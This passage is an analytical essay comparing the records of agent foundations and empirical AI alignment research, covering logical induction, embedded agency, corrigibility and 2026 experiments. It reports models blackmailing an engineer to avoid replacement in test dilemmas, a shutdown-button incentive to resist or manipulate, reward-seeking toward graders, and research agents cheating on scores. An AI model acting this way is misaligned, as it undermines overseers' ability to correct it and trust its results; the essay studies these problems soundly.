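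We can make some comparisons without exact figures. If two projects cost the same, we should prefer the one with the larger expected gain, and if their expected gains are equal, we should prefer the cheaper one. When one project offers more but also costs more, Duerr and Fischer rely on the judgement of competent scientists, who consider qualities such as a theory's likely accuracy, explanatory power and simplicity. They accept that reasonable scientists may disagree.

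Supporters of a tradition can easily be too optimistic about its future, but a published record is harder to exaggerate. I would therefore use past rates as evidence for the estimate. If B's supporters predict ten solutions from the next ten researchers, they should explain why the last twenty produced only six.

According to Fischer, the philosopher Jamie Shaw reviewed studies that compared referees' scores for papers and research proposals with their later success, measured for example by citations. Shaw concluded that the scores had some predictive value for less than five years but not for longer. Fischer doubts some of the conclusions Shaw draws from this but agrees that success in basic research is harder to predict.

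If so, it would be risky for every scientist to work in whichever tradition looks best. Laudan's rule for pursuit doesn't settle how a community should distribute its scientists, a question raised in NYU lecture notes on his work. Lichtenstein notes that Kuhn saw an advantage in disagreement here. When scientists judge promise differently, some work on each theory, and the community spreads its risk without anyone planning it.

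## What agent foundations and empirical alignment research have solved

Some AI alignment researchers work on agent foundations, while others run experiments on trained models. To compare the records of these two traditions, we first need to know which problems the researchers in each set out to solve and what they have done about them.

Results in these fields can be proofs, experimental findings or explanations, and researchers can have one without the others. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from exact definitions, whether or not any real system fits them. An experiment can show that a model now misbehaves less often on some test. An explanation gives the reason the model misbehaved or a remedy worked. Researchers may cut a failure rate almost to zero without knowing why their method worked, or prove a theorem about an ideal reasoner that nobody can build.

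### The problems agent foundations set itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a research agenda in December 2014. MIRI added "Agent Foundations" to the title in 2016 to distinguish this agenda from a new one about machine learning, according to a later note in its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein discussed AI systems much more intelligent than people. They thought testing such a system would not be enough, because it might find solutions its designers had never imagined. In one of their examples, researchers used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program found a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

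They therefore wanted an exact description of what a safe system is supposed to do. They compared this to chess, where Claude Shannon described ideal play in 1950 as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers know from the description what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Solving most of the agenda's problems would mean finding a description of this kind.

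Soares and Fallenstein chose problems partly because others were not working on them. For example, they left out program verification because many computer scientists were already working on it. They also looked for problems that people could not safely hand over to AI systems.

The agenda covers six topics but states fourteen technical problems and one philosophical one. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant later regrouped much of this material under four headings in *Embedded Agency* (2019). A count of problems could therefore start from four, six or fifteen. The five problems below cover the main topics except how to specify human values.

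### Being unsure about mathematics

Probability theory handles coin tosses well, but it has trouble with uncertainty about what follows from things we already know. To someone who doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of π, one in ten seems a sensible probability that it is a 7. But if the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the rules of probability, a statement can't be more probable than something that follows from it. Anyone who obeyed the rules would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

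The standard rules thus describe a reasoner that already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Real reasoners, including computers, have to work consequences out, which takes time.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed what they called a partial solution. Their reasoner gives a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities each day while a slow program proves theorems one after another. The reasoner should reach good probabilities long before the program finds the proofs.

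"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30 per cent is a price of 30 cents. The traders are computer programs that decide what to buy and sell based on the prices.

Suppose the reasoner has not yet run a certain program and prices "the output is 0" at 70 cents and "the output is 1" at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.30. At most one statement is true, so the trader will pay out at most $1 and make at least 30 cents. If the reasoner makes the same mistake about one program after another, the trader's profits will grow without limit.

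A trader can also profit if the reasoner misjudges how often something is true. Suppose the reasoner prices "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every digit. A trader who sells one share for each of 1,000 digits receives $300. About 100 of the digits will be 7s, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps about $200.

A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trading strategy can exploit for unlimited profit, provided the strategy runs in polynomial time and has a finite tolerance for risk. Polynomial time means that the work needed to choose the trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The limit on risk rules out traders who win only by betting ever larger sums that they might lose. A trader can still make some money, so the prices can be wrong for a while.

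Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can satisfy this definition. The algorithm caps every efficient trader's losses and combines the traders into a single trading firm, giving smaller shares to those further down the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be. Roughly speaking, if the firm would buy a share at a given price, the price should be higher, and if it would sell, the price should be lower. Balancing prices always exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly with prices. These prices keep the firm from making unlimited profits, so no trader in it can make them either.

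"Logical Induction" also proves that many desirable properties follow from the definition of a logical inductor alone. In the limit, a logical inductor's probabilities are consistent with one another, and every theorem gets a probability of 1. The inductor learns patterns among mathematical statements before anyone has proved those statements. If nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, it learns to give each one about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. It also learns what its own current probabilities are, without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

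The logical induction algorithm was an advance on earlier proposals because a computer can run it, at least in principle. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had described an attractive way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements in 2013, but Will Sawin and Demski proved the same year that no computer could approximate it.

The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledged that it wastes resources and does not select which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they imply very little about the quality of its probabilities on any particular day.

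### Learning and deciding from inside the world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Hutter described in 2000. The agent considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The model assumes that the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. But a real AI system runs on a computer that is part of the world, and someone can alter or unplug that computer.

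Soares and Fallenstein asked what should replace this picture. For an agent inside the world, the only possible environments are those that contain the agent, and nobody had a satisfactory way to describe these environments or to rank them by simplicity.

Researchers had often said that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, but usually without stating the failures exactly. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) attempts to define these failures and prove that they occur. It focuses on a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Such proofs show which repairs will not work, but they don't provide a theory of embedded agency. The paper also reviews progress towards such a theory using variants of AIXI.

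An agent inside the world also has trouble deciding what to do. Suppose it faces an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

If the agent treats its copy's choice as fixed, defecting always looks better, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. But the copy runs the same program, so the two will make the same choice. The only possible results are 3 points each or 1 point each, so the agent should cooperate.

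To reach this answer in general, an agent has to know what else would be different if its own program gave a different output. This is hard to define because the program gives only one output, so supposing that it gave another means supposing a contradiction. It is also unclear what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same method in another programming language, and one that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

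By 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues had some partial results on programs that can read each other's code before they play a game. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. The researchers proved that some programs of this kind reliably cooperate with each other and that no opponent can exploit them. These results apply to simple programs in a simple game.

Logical induction isn't a method for making decisions, though it seemed as if it might help with decision theory because it gives sensible probabilities to statements about what a program will do. Garrabrant himself published a post in 2017 called "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory", and decision theory was still one of the four headings in *Embedded Agency* two years later.

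### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI system might improve itself or design a better one, and we would want it to do so only if it had good reason to trust the result. It can't get that reason by predicting everything its successor will do, because then the successor would be no smarter than the original system. Similarly, anyone who could predict all of a grandmaster's moves could play as well as the grandmaster.

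The agent has to rely on a more general argument. It might reason that its own thinking is sound and its successor thinks the same way, so the successor's thinking must be sound too. This argument fails if the agent accepts only what it can prove. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that a successor using the same system will never derive a contradiction. It could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

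This is a proof that one natural approach does not work. Soares and Fallenstein called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. By 2014, researchers had found partial workarounds in toy models and shown that some of the difficulty remains when agents use probabilities instead of proofs.

Logical inductors avoid part of this problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the work, lists strong trust in its own reasoning among the properties of a logical inductor. It learns to rely on its future probabilities more than on its current ones. But these are its own probabilities for mathematical statements, and an agent that builds a different and smarter agent also needs to know what that agent will do.

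### Accepting correction

Soares and Fallenstein call an agent corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down. Most agents would not be corrigible, because an agent with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if someone switches it off.

In a simplified version of the shutdown button problem, an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if someone presses the button first, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. If we give it 20 points for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself or trick someone into doing so.

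The philosopher Stuart Armstrong suggested making the agent indifferent to shutdown. If it expects 10 points either way, it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown. Soares and Fallenstein considered this a partial solution. One weakness is that while the agent has no reason to sabotage the button, it also has no reason to repair it or to put a button on any new agent it builds.

They thought penalising deception wouldn't solve the problem, because a clever agent would look for forms of manipulation that the official definition didn't cover. They wanted an agent with no incentive to deceive, but nobody knew how to define one. In 2014 they wrote that a formal account of corrigibility "remains elusive".

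### How experimenters choose their problems

Empirical alignment research has no founding agenda of this kind, and its problems mostly come from what trained models do. Researchers see a model misbehave, form a hypothesis about the cause, test it with experiments and look for a remedy that also works in situations unlike those in training.

The two traditions started from partly overlapping lists of problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the institute's second agenda, on machine learning, to which it planned to devote about half its time. Taylor (2016) noted that many of the agenda's eight research areas already interested other machine-learning researchers. The areas included how to give a system the right objective and how to prevent harmful side effects when the objective is slightly wrong.

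One of the best-known problems in the empirical tradition resembles the shutdown button problem. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, models working as office assistants learned from emails that the engineer about to replace them was having an affair, and some tried to blackmail him.

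### Teaching a model why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behaviour from Anthropic's model, Claude. They mainly measured the average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any extra training, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 22 per cent.

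They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI had behaved well. Although the examples closely resembled the tests, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples by telling the AI to think carefully about ethics before it answered, and removed that instruction before training on its answers. The AI made the right choice in both sets of examples, but it discussed its reasons more often in the new set. The rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with more data.

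Another experiment used conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. The model has no dilemma and takes no action, so these examples look quite unlike the tests, but they worked just as well with far less data.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good choices | 30 million | 15% |
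| Similar dilemmas, good choices with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training.

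They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In the best of these experiments, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

The advice result is the most informative because advice would not have taught a model to pass the tests by memorisation alone. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit, in which an automated system looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests lowered the failure rates on the tests but did not improve audit results as much. Researchers who looked only at the tests might have thought this training had solved the problem when it had only hidden it.

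Kutasov and colleagues also have a partial explanation. They concluded that the blackmail came mostly from a gap in their training, rather than from training that accidentally rewarded it. Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. In the office scenario, the model probably fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. But they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work better than others.

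They don't claim to have solved alignment, either. They can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations, even though a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, never misbehaved on these tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic similarly thought that most current models were fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

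In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported an experiment in which AI agents did the research. The experiment covered ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and being tricked into helping with something harmful.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could see one another's results but were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

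The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The agents had three to five tests for each failure, and Chen and colleagues combined the shares of the gap closed on each test with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third, its ordinary average is 53 per cent but its geometric mean is zero. Large gains on some tests therefore could not make up for no gain on another, as they could in Laudan's sum.

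According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also did better than people, although the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, and the human ideas averaged 20 per cent. The best human idea came much closer, and Anthropic describes the agents' result as 20 per cent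 better than it.

The remedies may have made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten of the winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each fall was small enough to be chance, but it would be a strange coincidence if all ten were. These may be small losses of the kind that a count of Kuhn losses should include.

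A monitoring system found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result.

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

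Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because they thought this work was fairly safe to automate, since a test can show whether a remedy works. Soares and Fallenstein had looked for nearly the opposite, problems that people could not safely delegate, so success on the ten failures is little evidence about the problems in the 2014 agenda. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the research agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

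Another automated project is closer to the question of trusting a smarter system. People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't judge, so researchers study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their measure is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data, at a cost of about $18,000. This nearly solves the problem for that data, but it doesn't explain why anyone should trust a stronger model when there are no correct answers to check it against.

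### Measuring reward-seeking

A model can do well on a test because it behaves well, or because it has worked out what the test rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to measure the difference. The paper calls a model reward-seeking if it acts on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's answers, usually another program. In one example, someone asks a model for a random odd number, but stray text mentions a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

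Asking a model about its motives is unreliable, and it may not believe a note about the grader in its instructions. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed its beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks. They made two copies of the same model. One copy learned that graders prefer a certain style of computer code while users prefer another, and the second copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

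grader gap = how often a copy uses the style when the grader prefers it − how often a copy uses it when the grader prefers the opposite

Suppose the first copy uses the style 75 per cent of the time and the second 35 per cent. The gap is 40 percentage points, so the model tends to follow the grader rather than the user. A negative gap would mean that it tends to follow the user.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When they set users against the company's leaders instead, the gap stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

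The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model promises not to use a certain tool and then finds that it can't finish its task without that tool. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version of o3 than in the early version.

The researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The researchers also trained three models to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time.

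This experiment provided a measurement and some evidence that reinforcement learning can cause reward-seeking, but it did not reduce a failure. Since the versions of o3 had no safety training, it doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in the models that people use. It does affect how much we can learn from other experiments, because if a model behaves well only when it expects a grader to reward that, a lower rate of misbehaviour on a test may not carry over to ungraded situations.

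In their 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein anticipated a more extreme form of the problem. They argued that a very capable agent maximising a reward signal would try to take control of the signal, and that punishing it for this would teach it to deceive its programmers. Both traditions therefore recognise a version of the problem, though Soares and Fallenstein were reasoning about ideal agents and the 2026 experiment measured a real one.

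### The limits of looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to learn more about a model's motives by reading them from its internal workings. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but now concentrates more on work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

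A complete account proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on this method, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. They are becoming more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what a model writes.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly. Two leading teams have thus stopped treating a full explanation as their main aim, though neither has shown that a full explanation is impossible.

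Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carried over to new situations and some did not. But it suggests that their successes are not yet typical, and that researchers can't reliably predict which training will carry over.

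### The state of each problem

Whether a problem has been solved depends on how we word it, as it did with Mercury's orbit. A proof has solved the problem of whether a computer program can satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, but it is only part of a solution to the problem of how a real system should reason about mathematics it hasn't worked out. Likewise, Kutasov and colleagues have very nearly solved the problem of lowering Claude Sonnet 4's score on three tests, but they haven't solved the problem of preventing the tested behaviour everywhere.

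The table lists nothing as solved because it uses the broader wording, which is closer to what the researchers wanted. "Partly solved" means there is a positive result with important limits, and "set aside" means leading researchers no longer treat the problem as their main aim. A tradition recognises a problem if its own published work treats it as one. Each status has a date because several agent foundations entries rest on the 2014 agenda, and later work could change them.

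| Problem | Who recognises it | Kind of result | Status | Source for the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about unproved mathematics | Agent foundations | Proof that a computable method exists | Partly solved (2016) | Garrabrant and colleagues |
| Learning as part of the world | Agent foundations | Formal study of how AIXI fails | Open (2025) | Wyeth and Hutter |
| Deciding when others run similar programs | Agent foundations | Proofs for simple programs | Open (2014) | Soares and Fallenstein |
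| Trusting a smarter successor | Agent foundations | Proof of an obstacle, and ways around it in toy models | Partly solved (2014) | Soares and Fallenstein |
| Defining an agent that accepts correction | Agent foundations | Partial solution for a shutdown button | Open (2014) | Soares and Fallenstein |
| Blackmail and sabotage in fictional dilemmas | Empirical research; related to accepting correction | Reduction from 22% to about 1%, with a partial explanation | Partly solved (2026) | Kutasov and colleagues |
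| Ten measurable failures in small models | Empirical research | Reduction, closing 26% to 96% of the gap | Partly solved (2026) | Chen and colleagues; Anthropic |
| Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one | Empirical research; related to trusting a successor | Score of 0.97 out of 1 on one set of chat data | Partly solved (2026) | Anthropic |
| Reward-seeking | Both, in different forms | Measurement, with evidence about a cause | Open (2026) | Højmark and colleagues |
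| Predicting which alignment training will carry over | Empirical research | Partial explanation | Open (2026) | Kutasov and colleagues; Lindsey |
| Fully explaining how a model works | Empirical research | Incomplete explanation | Set aside (2026) | Lindsey |

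## Testing the claim that empirical alignment research did better

Under the status table's broad wording, neither tradition has fully solved any of the eleven problems, so people who say that empirical alignment research has outperformed agent foundations can't mean that only one side finished its work. They could mean that experimenters have solved more of their own problems, or more of the problems that both sides recognise. They could mean that experimenters are ahead once we add up every success and failure, or that they have achieved more per researcher. They could also mean that experiments are the more promising approach from now on.

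### What researchers and funders have said

Nobody prominent seems to have made the claim outright. The closest thing to it is a judgement Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published in 2016, when deciding whether to fund MIRI. It thought MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on the agent foundations agenda. It also thought the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might support, though it called this conclusion particularly tentative.

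MIRI had picked five of its best results from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the four that existed as papers. With one exception, they mostly found the work neither trivial nor impressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

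That harsh assessment covers less than it seems to. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, so no outside reviewer saw it. The review also covered no experimental work, so it can't show which tradition had the better record. MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative, as it had predicted. It had said that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, we can learn little from the reviews, but any research group could give the same explanation for a bad review.

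In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic made a forecast rather than an assessment of past research. It expected empirically grounded research to "have the most relevance and impact", because there are too many possible systems and failures to explore by thought alone. It worried that theorists would concentrate on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. But it didn't exclude theory, and said that good experiments often make better theory possible. Anthropic's view is not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy's, since two of the funder's four advisers, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah, later helped to found the company.

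Jan Leike, who runs an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that automated audits had found the company's models becoming much better aligned over six months of 2025. He also reported that simple training methods had reduced the kind of misbehaviour seen in the blackmail tests to essentially zero. But he was comparing newer models with older ones, not experimental research with theoretical research, and he said that aligning systems whose actions people can't understand was still unsolved.

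MIRI is pessimistic about its own theoretical work, but it doesn't concede that empirical work did better. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that not much progress had been made relative to what was required, "including at MIRI", and that most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. The update also quotes Soares as saying that a research effort had "largely failed", but he was referring to an engineering-heavy programme that MIRI began in 2017, not to agent foundations.

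Some people at MIRI are much more positive about agent foundations. In a discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee, Duncan Sabien, gave his personal opinion that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time". He said it had produced a great deal of good research and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He was describing the team's influence and did not say which problems it had solved.

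The most direct criticism of the other side's work also comes from MIRI. In 2022, Soares argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* that current research proposals neglected the hardest part of the problem. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point extend to many new areas but its good behaviour would not, so methods that had worked until then would fail. In an earlier post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody was focusing on the technical challenges that seemed most central to him.

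Alex Altair, who now works on agent foundations, made a related case in *Agent foundations* (2025). He thinks what makes something an agent doesn't depend on what it is made of, so researchers can study agents mathematically without experimenting on any particular system. He admits this makes the research harder, and that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to study. But he thinks this kind of research is necessary for a good future.

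These defenders say that the problems of agent foundations are the ones that matter, but none of them says that it has solved more problems than experimenters have. Supporters of empirical work mostly point to what they can measure. The two sides therefore give different answers to Kuhn's question about which problems it is more significant to have solved.

### Whether each side has solved its own problems

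Each tradition recognises six problems in the status table, if we include reward-seeking on both lists. The table marks two as partly solved for agent foundations and three for empirical research. Empirical research therefore leads by one, but that lead depends on how we count.

| How we count | Agent foundations | Empirical research |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions only | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Partly solved | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
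| Any positive result, however limited | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Partly solved, with logical induction split into five results | 6 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
| Partly solved, with the ten measurable failures listed separately | 2 of 6 | 12 of 15 |

Under the more generous standard in the third row, agent foundations gets credit for its proofs about programs that cooperate and for Armstrong's idea about the shutdown button. Empirical research gets credit for measuring reward-seeking and for partly explaining why some training carries over to new situations.

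Either side can improve its tally by counting its best result as progress on several problems. Experimenters can fairly treat deception and sycophancy as separate problems. It is equally fair for agent foundations researchers to say that logical induction makes progress on three separate problems: giving consistent probabilities, learning patterns before anyone proves them, and knowing one's own beliefs.

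The dates of the sources favour empirical research, since three of the five entries for agent foundations alone rest on the 2014 agenda, while every empirical entry is from 2026. Research on the older problems has continued. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists ten pieces of agent foundations work from that year and nineteen more under corrigibility, including a proposal by Elliott Thornley for agents that people can shut down. The table's entry for accepting correction could well be out of date, although a list of publications doesn't show that anyone solved a problem.

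The two sides also chose problems for different reasons. Empirical researchers chose failures because tests could measure them, while the other side chose problems because others were neglecting them. We would expect the empirical researchers to get results faster even if both groups were equally good at research.

The evidence supports the claim that experimenters have made recent, measurable progress on several problems they chose, but it doesn't show that they have solved a clearly larger share of their problems than agent foundations researchers have.

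### Problems that both sides recognise

Comparing the two traditions on shared problems would avoid this difficulty, but reward-seeking is the only problem on both lists, and neither tradition has solved it. Under a strict definition of a shared problem, the two traditions are therefore tied.

The two sides have more questions in common if we state the questions broadly. In the status table, for example, the blackmail tests are related to accepting correction, and supervising a strong model with a weak one is related to trusting a smarter successor. But which side is ahead on these questions depends on how we state them.

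Experimenters are clearly ahead on the problem of making existing models less likely to blackmail the people who want to replace them. They have methods that work on the available tests, while the status table contains no agent foundations result that changed how a trained model behaves.

Suppose the problem is instead how to design an agent that would have no reason to resist correction, however capable it became. Armstrong's proposal is an attempt at a solution, while a low rate of blackmail on three tests doesn't show how to design such an agent. Neither the theorists nor the empirical researchers have solved this version of the problem, but the theorists have arguably done more to explain why it is hard.

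The claim that empirical research did better is therefore strongest when it is narrow. Experimenters have done more to reduce measured misbehaviour in the models people actually build. Agent foundations researchers would probably not dispute this, because most of them were not trying to reduce it.

### The net total

Laudan's formula doesn't account for partly solved problems, so to use it we have to count partial results as solutions. Empirical research has then solved three problems that agent foundations hasn't, and agent foundations has solved two that empirical research hasn't. If we weight the problems equally and assume there are no conceptual problems, empirical research leads by 2 × (3 − 2) = 2.

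If we list the ten measurable failures separately, empirical research's lead grows to 2 × (12 − 2) = 20. If we count them as one result and split logical induction into five, agent foundations leads by 6. Without any splitting, agent foundations still leads if its two partial results matter, on average, more than one and a half times as much as the three empirical ones. Many people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans would give the partial results at least that much weight, but many who work on current models would give them much less.

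The ranking in these figures changes under divisions and weights that reasonable people could choose. The evidence therefore doesn't support a claim that either tradition has a higher net total, and the figures are not worth reporting as scores.

The formula also leaves out conceptual problems unless someone lists them, and the status table doesn't list them. Agent foundations has several, such as what counts as a copy of an agent. Empirical research has some too. For example, an automated audit relies on one model's judgement of another's behaviour, and it isn't obvious that the judge's scores measure alignment.

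### What the formula leaves out

Even if everyone agreed on the total, it would miss much of what people want to know about alignment research, because Laudan's formula gives no weight to problems that neither side has solved. The most important problem, keeping a system safe when it is much more capable than the people supervising it, is still unsolved, so including it would not change any of the figures above.

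Another weakness is that the formula rewards clear concepts only by removing a penalty. If a tradition starts with three confused concepts and clears up all of them, its penalty falls from three to zero, the same penalty as a tradition that never used those concepts. Discovering a confusion can even lower a tradition's score. Wyeth and Hutter's proofs that AIXI fails in certain ways are useful to anyone who wants a better theory, but they could simply add to AIXI's faults in Laudan's count.

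The formula also gives no credit for identifying a problem that someone else later solves. Open Philanthropy said that MIRI was writing publicly and in depth about value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually value, as early as 2001, when very few others were. If this work later helped experimenters decide what to test, the formula would still give the experimenters all the credit for the solutions. Shan's account of progress, which gives credit for new ways of defining problems, would rate MIRI's early work higher.

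Not every definition deserves credit, since someone can define a term exactly without helping anybody solve a problem. Open Philanthropy's advisers generally doubted that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing risk. To claim credit for a concept, its supporters should be able to name a later result that depended on it.

A more basic difficulty is that an anomaly requires a rival. Descartes and Newton were both trying to explain how the planets move, so it made sense to count Descartes's success against Newton. Logical induction is not an attempt to explain why Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer, and nobody expects Kutasov and colleagues' training methods to give probabilities to unproved theorems. If the two traditions complement each other, we should not count either one's successes as the other's failures. The empirical lead from the status table then falls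 from 2 to 1. Even that lead is hard to interpret, because we may need both traditions, as engineers need both a theory of structures and tests of materials to build a bridge.

This view has some support on both sides. Anthropic expects experiments to improve theory. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with its decision to put communications and policy ahead of research. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and use its experience with agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support safety standards.

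If the traditions are complementary, there may also be few Kuhn losses to count. Agent foundations researchers had not solved most of the problems they set themselves, and anything they proved still holds even if nobody is working on the subject. The field could still lose the habit of asking certain questions, along with the people who know how to work on them, and a count of solved problems would not show that loss.

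A total also can't show whether an AI system is safe enough. A system that meets nine of ten safety requirements gets nine points, even if the one it fails is that it must not help anyone build a biological weapon. To judge safety, we need a minimum standard for each requirement. Chen and colleagues' geometric mean helps a little, because a method that achieves nothing on one test scores zero overall, but a method can still score well without being good enough for a dangerous system.

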